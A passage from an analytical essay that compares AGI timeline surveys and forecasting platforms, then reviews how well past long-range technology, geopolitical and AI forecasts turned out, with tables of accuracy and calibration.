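| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The first and last rows are similar, but comparing them is a poor way to judge how much opinion changed in twelve years. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could do *most* human professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. They also asked respondents to name years, which tends to produce earlier dates, and some of their respondents came from a conference devoted to AGI.

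The later rows are easier to compare. Grace (2022) writes in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the 2022 questionnaire was as similar to the 2016 one as practical. She notes that the expected wait fell by eight years between the two surveys. Six of those years had passed in the meantime, so researchers had moved the expected date only two years earlier.

The big change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date moved about twelve years earlier. (The paper on the 2023 survey gives thirteen years because it uses 2060 as the date from the 2022 survey.) OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two. In the next survey, the date moved another five years earlier. The December 2024 answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they don't reflect anything AI systems did in 2025 or 2026.

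Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small poll from October 2026, in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers about AGI. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. About 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it in three to five years, and 4% said that it would never come.

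These are shares of people, so the 66% who chose "already" or "within five years" doesn't mean there is a 66% probability of AGI within five years. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Since 52% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, at least 18% must think both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or is less than five years away. Perhaps they expect the breakthrough soon, or perhaps those who think AGI exists believe the breakthrough has already happened.

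Metaculus forecasts for AGI have moved both earlier and later. In 2020, the median for its "first general" question was about 50 years away. According to 80,000 Hours, by February 2026 forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year before, so the median wait had grown from about six years to about seven. By July 2026 the median had moved slightly earlier, to October 2032.

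Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and 80,000 Hours suspects that its AGI questions attract people who are unusually interested in AI. Two other groups answered a question with the same definition of AGI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where experts and superforecasters debated long-run risks, 33 superforecasters gave a median probability of 25% that AGI would arrive by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave a probability of about 28% by 2030.

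The two groups both have good records, yet their forecasts on the same question differ by nearly two decades. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts explains some of the gap. But Samotsvety's members, like Metaculus users, had chosen to spend their time on AI, and people who expect AI to matter soon are more likely to do so.

AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved back and forth more quickly than those in any of the surveys. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. Four months later, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

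*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives four reasons for the second move. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend since 2024. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of how long the "time horizon" takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% success, from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

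That last judgment, one person's revised sense of what the job requires, could account for more than a third of the shift of roughly a year and a half, with no change in the measured trend. Going from a one-year horizon to a three-year horizon takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling.

### Reading the LEAP forecast

LEAP's headline date of 2050 is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the overall chances are roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by about 2057.

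The 2057 date is an interpolation. An overall probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the conditional probabilities of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, which gives a date of about 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their conditional median was 2047, so their overall probability by 2047 is 40%.

How rough these figures are depends on which experts gave which answers. Suppose the panel has only three members:

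| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Expert B | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Expert C | 30% | 50% | 15% |

The median of the first column is 80% and that of the second is 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the median of the experts' own overall chances is 24%. If B and C swapped their answers in the second column, that median would be 40%.

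Multiplying works when the experts most confident of AGI this century also expect it soonest. That seems likely to be roughly true, since many reasons to expect AGI early should also be reasons to expect it before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute could remove the doubt by multiplying each panellist's own two answers and publishing the median of the results.

One advantage of LEAP over the AI Impacts surveys is that many of the same people answer repeatedly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, respondents predicted where AI would rank by 2040 on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

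A change in who replied can't explain those increases. They were small, though, and individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

In spring 2026, experts on average gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Together, that is a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, compared with a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A few very high answers can raise an average much more than a median, so the two figures aren't fully comparable. Still, some panelists seem to expect enormous effects from AI that doesn't meet LEAP's definition of AGI.

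The panel also forecast when AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Experts and superforecasters were about as far apart on this question as they were on AGI, even though the milestone is nearer and narrower.

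### The three-scenario question

LEAP's figures for AI progress by 2030 are the expected shares of its panel's votes for three scenarios. The "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks, has 23%, which the institute first reported as a probability and then corrected. *Introducing LEAP* gave 28% for a "slow" scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society, which leaves 49% for the "moderate" one.

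An expert who is sure that "rapid" will get 23% of the votes gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. So the 23% isn't comparable to the 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and nobody can convert it into a probability without knowing how divided each expert expected the panel to be.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), which pointed out the misreporting, also calls even the slowest scenario extremely aggressive. The new wording doesn't address that complaint. Panellists who expect less progress than the slow scenario describes have no better option, so the 28% could include experts who expect AI to stall as well as those who expect it to become a capable assistant.

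## How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

Nobody can grade today's AGI forecasts yet, but people have been predicting arrival dates for other technologies since at least the 1960s, and many of those dates have passed. Researchers who checked these forecasts usually found that fewer than half came true on time. That figure is hard to interpret because almost none of the forecasters said how confident they were.

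### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Richard Albright graded the list in 2002. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes Albright's method. Eight experts from a range of scientific fields rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its ratings averaged 2 or lower.

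About 45% of the forecasts passed, and those about computing and communications did best. The experts gave some of their highest marks to the forecasts that businesses would use computers widely and that people would receive satellite broadcasts at home. They gave some of their lowest to the forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Whether 45% is a bad result depends on what Kahn and Wiener expected. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. They may have meant that 90–95% of the innovations would arrive, or that 90–95% of them each had a good chance, which Muehlhauser puts at perhaps 65–90%.

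He prefers the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which it describes as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so everything on the main list should have had a probability above 83%.

That reading relies heavily on a phrase in parentheses, and Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they look overconfident on the milder reading too. If they gave about 92 of the innovations a 65% chance each, they should have expected about 60 to arrive, even if they expected none of the others.

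### Larger collections

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, graded about 300 technology forecasts. Those that looked more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter-range ones, and those based on quantitative data were more accurate than those based on other methods. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned a follow-up from the same research group to find out whether this held for long-range forecasts in other fields.

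*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including reports by the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. Eight were too vague to assess, and the researchers could establish what had happened for only 435 of the rest.

A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast that an event would happen in 2000 was successful if it happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster had given a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it. By this standard, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for forecasts about technology, compared with a high of 41% for population and a low of 18% for the economy.

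Mullins concluded that accuracy didn't depend on how far ahead people looked. But the grading rule is more generous to longer forecasts, because the allowed window grows with the forecast period. The window is about seven years for a ten-year forecast and about nineteen for a thirty-year forecast. The table shows the success rates after Mullins dropped 12 forecasts with extreme errors, alongside the report's own estimate of how often a random guess would succeed.

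| Forecast period | Forecasts | Success rate | Success rate of a random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 124 | 34% | 13–22% |
| 21–36 years | 252 | 37% | 23–38% |

In this study, ten-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as guesses. Forecasts of more than twenty years had a much smaller advantage over guesses, and may have had none.

Mullins also found that forecasters were about as likely to predict a date that was too late as one that was too early. This comparison covers only the 236 forecasts for which the researchers could date the event, so it leaves out predictions of things that never happened, such as a moon colony in 2000. That omission may explain why *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading rather than a systematic survey, concludes that futurists have been fairly good at saying what would become feasible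 but often too optimistic about when.

One retrospective, *Long-term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), was much more favourable. It graded forecasts various authors made in the 1990s about military technology around 2020, and found an average accuracy of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were more accurate than those about physical effects such as firepower, much as computing had done best on Kahn and Wiener's list. The 0.76 is an average score rather than the share of forecasts that came true, so it can't be compared directly with the 35% or the 45%.

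### RAND's panel of experts

The oldest document in Mullins's collection is also the most similar to a modern AGI survey. It is a 1964 report by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND, a US research institute, who asked panels of experts when various developments would happen, in some cases up to 50 years ahead. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own.

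Mullins graded 61 of the study's forecasts and counted 11 as successes, or 18%. (The report's table gives 16.4%, which would be 10 out of 61.) About a quarter of the expert forecasts in the collection were for 36 years ahead, and all of those failed. None of the graded forecasts were for further ahead, so the report does not grade the panel's dates after 2000.

Some of these failures come more from the wording of the forecasts than from the experts' judgment. The panel predicted that by 1984 soldiers would carry a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament", and must have meant something other than the bazooka, which the US Army introduced in 1942. But the graders matched the prediction to the bazooka and recorded an error of 42 years.

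After the exclusions, expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, while random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time. These figures don't support Mullins's claim that every forecasting method, including expert opinion, beat random guessing. The statistical test checked only whether a method was clearly worse than guessing, and with 58 forecasts the difference was too small to show whether the experts were better, worse or the same.

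The study's best-known finding is that extrapolating trends works better than asking experts. Forecasts from quantitative trends succeeded 48% of the time. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from the RAND study, and half of the 80 trend forecasts came from a single UN report on urban and rural population. Population changes slowly, and most adults in 1990 had already been born by 1969. The comparison may therefore reflect the subjects of the forecasts as much as the methods.

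### Why the record teaches so little

Luke Muehlhauser had commissioned the Mullins study for Open Philanthropy and found it hard to learn from. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he gives seven reasons why the same is true of the whole record:

- **Vague wording.** RAND's panel expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It's unclear whether a chess computer would count.
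- **Missing facts.** A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The graders found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.
- **No probabilities.** Most forecasters gave no confidence level, or used words such as "likely", which different people use for very different probabilities.
- **No baseline.** Without knowing how well a simple method would have done, one can't tell whether the forecasts were difficult.
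- **Weak incentives.** Few forecasters expected anyone to check, and in the best-known exercises it seems that nobody connected with the original study ever did.
- **No way to identify causes.** If one method does better than another, the reason may be the people who used it or the subjects they chose.
- **Doubtful relevance.** Past forecasters answered different kinds of questions, with different training, from the people who now want to learn from them.

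The lack of stated probabilities is the biggest obstacle to judging these forecasts. Kahn and Wiener's 45 successes would show almost perfect calibration if they had given each innovation a 45% chance, but severe overconfidence if they had given each a 90% chance. A success rate alone therefore can't show whether long-range forecasters are overconfident.

The missing baselines matter nearly as much, because anyone can be right by choosing easy questions. Muehlhauser's example is a forecast that world population will exceed five billion in ten years. He would like to compare each set of forecasts with a poll of educated people taken at the same time, or with a simple continuation of the previous trend. Mullins's random guess is a poor substitute because it ignores what people already knew about the subject, so a forecaster can beat it just by knowing, for example, that cities tend to grow.

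### The dispute over famous futurists

People still draw conclusions from this record, partly to judge how seriously to take predictions about AI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He chose them because they had thought carefully about developments somewhat like AI, and because they were famous for their fiction rather than for accurate predictions.

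Arb spent about eight weeks assessing predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Based on that work, Karnofsky (2022) concluded in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine* that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". He thinks current predictions about transformative AI are probably better bets than theirs. Even if they are only equally good, he argues, they deserve much more attention than they get.

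The software engineer Dan Luu graded a different group and came to the opposite conclusion. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for predictions old enough and clear enough to check. Of these, 10% of Patrick Dixon's had come true, 7% of Ray Kurzweil's and 3% of Michio Kaku's. Several other futurists had been too vague to score. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a forum post introducing his essay, Luu also argues that this poor record counts against present-day attempts to predict the distant future.

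Kurzweil's accuracy figure depends heavily on who grades his predictions, even when the outcomes are already in the past. An article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had credited him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct". Luu checked the list that the article cited and got 7%.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post also found Arb's grades debatable, citing Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked it as incorrect, although Yuri Gagarin went into space in 1961. A reader who takes "space travel" to mean commercial trips for the public might agree with Arb.

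Luu's explanation of the errors is more useful than his percentages. He says Kurzweil looked at the shape of a curve without asking what produced it, then rounded in favour of his theory. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. According to Luu, the actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide rise came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil later moved his predicted date for this to 2029.

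For contrast, Luu looked at people he remembered as good predictors. One was the programmer Steve Yegge, who in 2004 made nine predictions about the software industry, mostly for the next five to ten years. About half came true as written. Luu thinks Yegge did better because he knew the industry in detail. Luu admits that choosing people from memory introduces bias, since people tend to remember those who turned out to be right.

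The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, but he mostly took the safe side against people who had made rash claims. As Luu notes, someone using this approach can't predict a big change until it is already very likely. Someone who had bet against every bold technology forecast since 1964 would have an excellent record but would have failed to predict the internet.

Karnofsky and Luu therefore disagree less about the facts than it seems. They graded different people by different standards, and neither could compare the predictions with what an informed person would have said at the time. Their grades are compatible with the view that bold predictions with dates usually fail as written, but they don't show how likely such a prediction should have seemed when it was made.

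### A study with stated probabilities

Answering that question requires probability forecasts made long enough ago to check. Almost the only long-range example is in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous, collected the forecasts in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to a larger project on political experts. The last of the 25-year forecasts could be checked in 2022.

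Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare that it had nuclear weapons and back this up with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a particular border would change or a region would secede. The researchers chose cases that were neither hopeless nor obvious, so they asked about Pakistan and North Korea but not Iceland.

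Participants counted as experts if they had worked seriously on the topic. The first group had four experts on nuclear proliferation and the second had eleven. There were also nine experts on borders. The non-experts were also highly educated.

The researchers graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

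In the table, the "base rate" forecaster gives every case the same probability, equal to how often changes happened. No real forecaster could have known that frequency in advance.

| Question and horizon | Changes that happened | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
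| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, but even at 25 years they did better than the base rate. Nuclear experts were clearly more accurate than non-experts. In their 25-year forecasts, experts gave an average probability of 72% to cases in which a country went nuclear and 9% to those in which it didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. When experts gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so their advantage didn't come simply from predicting proliferation more often.

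Expertise on borders brought no advantage. In 25-year forecasts, border experts gave the changes that happened an average probability of 37%, and non-experts gave them 41%. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a nuclear bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political scientists have no equally firm account of why borders move. If so, expertise is a reason to trust a forecast only when the subject is similarly well understood.

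Both groups were fairly well calibrated overall. At 25 years, forecasters set the chance of a country going nuclear about six percentage points too high on average and the chance of a border change about three points too low. This is better than one would expect from the technology retrospectives, but the test was also easier. Most cases involved no change, and 65% of answers were zero, partly because the scale moved in steps of 10 points and forecasters had to round small probabilities to 0 or 10%.

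The researchers picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters what they call a sporting chance, which probably made everyone's forecasting look better. The samples were small. Participants also spent only about a minute on each country, so the results may understate what experts can do.

### Did the probabilities rise enough with time?

Participants' average probability rose by 4 points from the 5-year to the 10-year forecast and by another 8 from the 10-year to the 25-year forecast. The instructions had told them that a cumulative probability can never fall, so whether their answers rose by a sensible amount is a harder test than whether they rose at all.

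If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. The forecasts fitted this compounding better than simple addition, which would give 40% and 100%. But most people who started at 10% or more raised their answers too little for the longer periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the compounded figures and were also the most accurate.

Tetlock and colleagues think that forecasters stayed too close to their first number. They also consider whether forecasters expected the risk to change over time, but doubt that this explains the results for this period. A forecaster who is unsure how large the risk is may also have good reason to raise her answers slowly. Suppose she thinks that a country's risk in each five-year period is equally likely to be zero or 40%. Her five-year answer should be 20%, but her 25-year answer should be only 46%, because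 she gives a 50% chance that the country will never act. The same reasoning applies to someone who isn't sure whether AGI is possible with anything like current methods.

### Nuclear war by 2047 and 2097

In 1997 the participants also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. These are rare examples of 50-year and 100-year probabilities from people whose shorter-range forecasts have been scored.

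| Average forecast | By 2007 | By 2022 | By 2047 | By 2097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Non-experts | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

The experts gave nuclear war a lower probability over the first 25 years, and they scored better because none occurred. The two groups' probabilities for 2047 and 2097 are nearly the same, so Tetlock and colleagues conclude that the experts' better record can't help anyone choose between the long-range forecasts.

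If we treat each average as one person's forecast and account for the absence of a war before 2022, the experts' chance of a war by 2047 becomes about 20% (0.18 ÷ 0.89) and the non-experts' about 15% (0.12 ÷ 0.82). The experts were less worried than the non-experts at first but are now more worried. With 34 people the difference may be due to chance, but it shows that a forecaster can score well over 25 years without being optimistic about the next 25.

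A single event could also have reversed the ranking. Had a nuclear war broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts (0.85 against 0.73), because they had been more confident that it wouldn't happen. The arrival of AGI could reverse a ranking of AGI forecasters in the same way.

Participants' general beliefs mattered more in longer-range forecasts. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave higher chances of war, and this correlation strengthened from 0.55 for the ten-year question to 0.77 for the hundred-year question. People had little specific evidence about the 2090s, so they seem to have relied on their general view of how the world works.

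The researchers tried to estimate accuracy beyond 25 years by extending the curve of past errors. On this projection, after a century the nuclear experts would still do better than someone who always answers 50%, while the border forecasters would do no better than that just after 50 years. But 50% is a very poor forecast for rare events. Someone who answered "no change" to every nuclear question would have had an error score of 0.12 at 25 years, about half the score from always answering 50%.

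### Error bands tested on past costs

Researchers can also test long-range forecasts on past data, without waiting for the outcomes. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond did this in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using historical costs for 53 technologies. For each technology, they took a past year, estimated the trend from the data before it, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for many starting years, which gave them a large number of errors to study.

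They modelled the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. The cost falls by some average percentage each year, and a random shock is added to that fall. The shocks persist, so that after one bad year the cost doesn't automatically return to the old trend line. In the simplest version of the model, a forecast *τ* years ahead, based on *m* years of past changes, has an error with a variance of about

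*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of one year's shock. The first term comes from the shocks still to come. The second comes from not knowing the true trend, since a small mistake in the annual rate adds up every year. It grows with the square of the horizon, so it dominates long forecasts.

If the typical shock is 10% and the forecaster has five years of data, the typical error is a factor of about 1.4 after five years and 2.7 after 20. If the model still held, the typical error would be a factor of about 10 after 50 years and almost 100 after a century. With 30 years of data instead of five, the typical error after 50 years would be a factor of about 3.

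Farmer and Lafond found that this formula, adjusted for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years, matched the actual forecast errors well across very different technologies, at horizons of up to about 20 years. So someone forecasting the cost of solar panels in 2040 can give a band and cite evidence that similar bands have been about the right width.

This method is only partly useful for forecasting AGI, because it needs a quantity that people have measured every year and it describes technologies that already exist. It could give a band for the cost of computing in 2040, but it can't show how much computing AGI needs or whether more computing is enough. It does show that forecasters who extend a short trend should widen their bands quickly as they look further ahead, because after a few decades most of the error comes from misestimating the slope.

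### What exists at each horizon

| Horizon | Forecasts graded as right or wrong | Forecasts with tested probabilities or error bands |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Many, including some of Fye and colleagues' 300 | Tetlock's 5-year forecasts; Farmer and Lafond's cost bands |
| 20 years | Kahn and Wiener's list; most of Mullins's collection; Kott and Perconti's military forecasts | Tetlock's 10-year and 25-year forecasts; Farmer and Lafond's cost bands |
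| 50 years | None in these collections, where the longest is 36 years | None yet; the nuclear war question stays open until 2047 |
| 100 years | None | None yet; the nuclear war question stays open until 2097 |

Some evidence supports giving a 20-year AGI probability, though most of it comes from subjects that change more slowly and are better understood than AI. It suggests that people can tell likely from unlikely events 25 years ahead when they understand what causes them, and that a prediction that a new technology will arrive by a specific date deserves less confidence than the forecaster usually has in it.

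A forecaster looking 50 or 100 years ahead has to rely on argument, or on curves fitted to much shorter periods. The nuclear war forecasts won't help much even once the outcome is known, because all 34 people were forecasting the same event.

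## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Researchers have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and the earliest of those dates passed decades ago without it. Forecasters have more often underestimated progress on narrower measures, such as an AI's score on a mathematics test.

### The early optimists

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that a small group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses this prediction and four others. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected his field to largely solve the problem of creating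 artificial intelligence within a generation.

Other early predictors were just as hopeful. AI Impacts (2015) examined public predictions of human-level AI and found a median wait of 30 years. The six earliest predictors all expected a shorter wait, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

People who volunteer a prediction in public often have something exciting to announce. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates for human-level AI about a decade later. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions in that era, and most respondents seem to have thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. Simon and Minsky were badly wrong, but their views may not have been typical of their field.

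### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year by which they saw a 50% chance if they gave probabilities.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI predictions. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. There was more support for the second joke, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. About 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones were for 16 to 25 years ahead, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They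 concluded that experts added no value.

That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for whether someone was an expert. The pair had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. An expert who gave an argument for her date therefore counted as a non-expert, and several people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations:

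| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a great deal after all. Armstrong still sees a tendency to predict a wait of 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, though he calls the data "incredibly sparse". The tendency is weak among ordinary AI researchers.

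The data can't show that the predicted date keeps receding, either, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for it to recede. The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. By 2012 every prediction whose date had passed had failed, but predictions that put AI a hundred years away could not have failed yet, so the failed predictions were bound to be ones that had expected AI sooner.

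Clustering around a popular number is a reason to doubt that people calculated their dates carefully, but it doesn't show whether the dates are right, too early or too late. Among AGI researchers who made predictions from 2000 onwards, the median date was 2033, within a year or so of Metaculus's current median for its "first general" question.

### Milestones in the researcher surveys

The AI Impacts surveys are a better test because respondents give probabilities and the questions include tasks that AI could complete soon. In 2016, researchers estimated when each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if a leading lab could build a system to do it within a year, if the lab chose to.

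Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later, allowing a year for building. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, when the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. Sorting his table by the chance they gave each task shows how well the probabilities matched:

| Chance of being feasible within 5.5 years | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
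| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been 0.27 if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything sooner by the same factor, so they were about right on the overall pace.

The researchers were worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, although choosing that figure would have required knowing in advance how many would succeed. Levermore rounded most of the researchers' probabilities down, which makes their score look somewhat worse than it should.

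AI Impacts asked about the same tasks again in 2022, and this time the researchers' forecast dates were far too late. In 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* counted nine tasks that AI had achieved before the researchers' median date. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved that early. AI had already done some of the tasks when AI Impacts asked. For example, an AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers' median date for that standard of play was 2027.

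ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Perhaps respondents assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something AI could already do, but AI had not yet reached these five when they answered.

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a task of that difficulty, whatever the year. The typical milestone moved three years later between the two surveys. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept to fixed waits, and not at all if they had kept to fixed dates. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because "about six years" happened to be a good answer in 2016 and a terrible one in 2022. Forecasts for a few tasks moved sharply earlier. The date for AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, went from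 2051 to 2027.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT took place in the same year as the second of those surveys, also before ChatGPT's release. Its participants answered 172 questions, and the outcomes of 38 were known by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists four results on which participants underestimated AI. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

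| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had given that result almost four times the probability that superforecasters had. The four results aren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. If we treat them as one surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of only two to four, compared with about 65 if we multiply the ratios as though the results were independent.

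A general optimism about the technology they work on may partly explain why experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters. Experts also predicted faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts were therefore less accurate. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median climate expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

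Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The formulas were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend formula.

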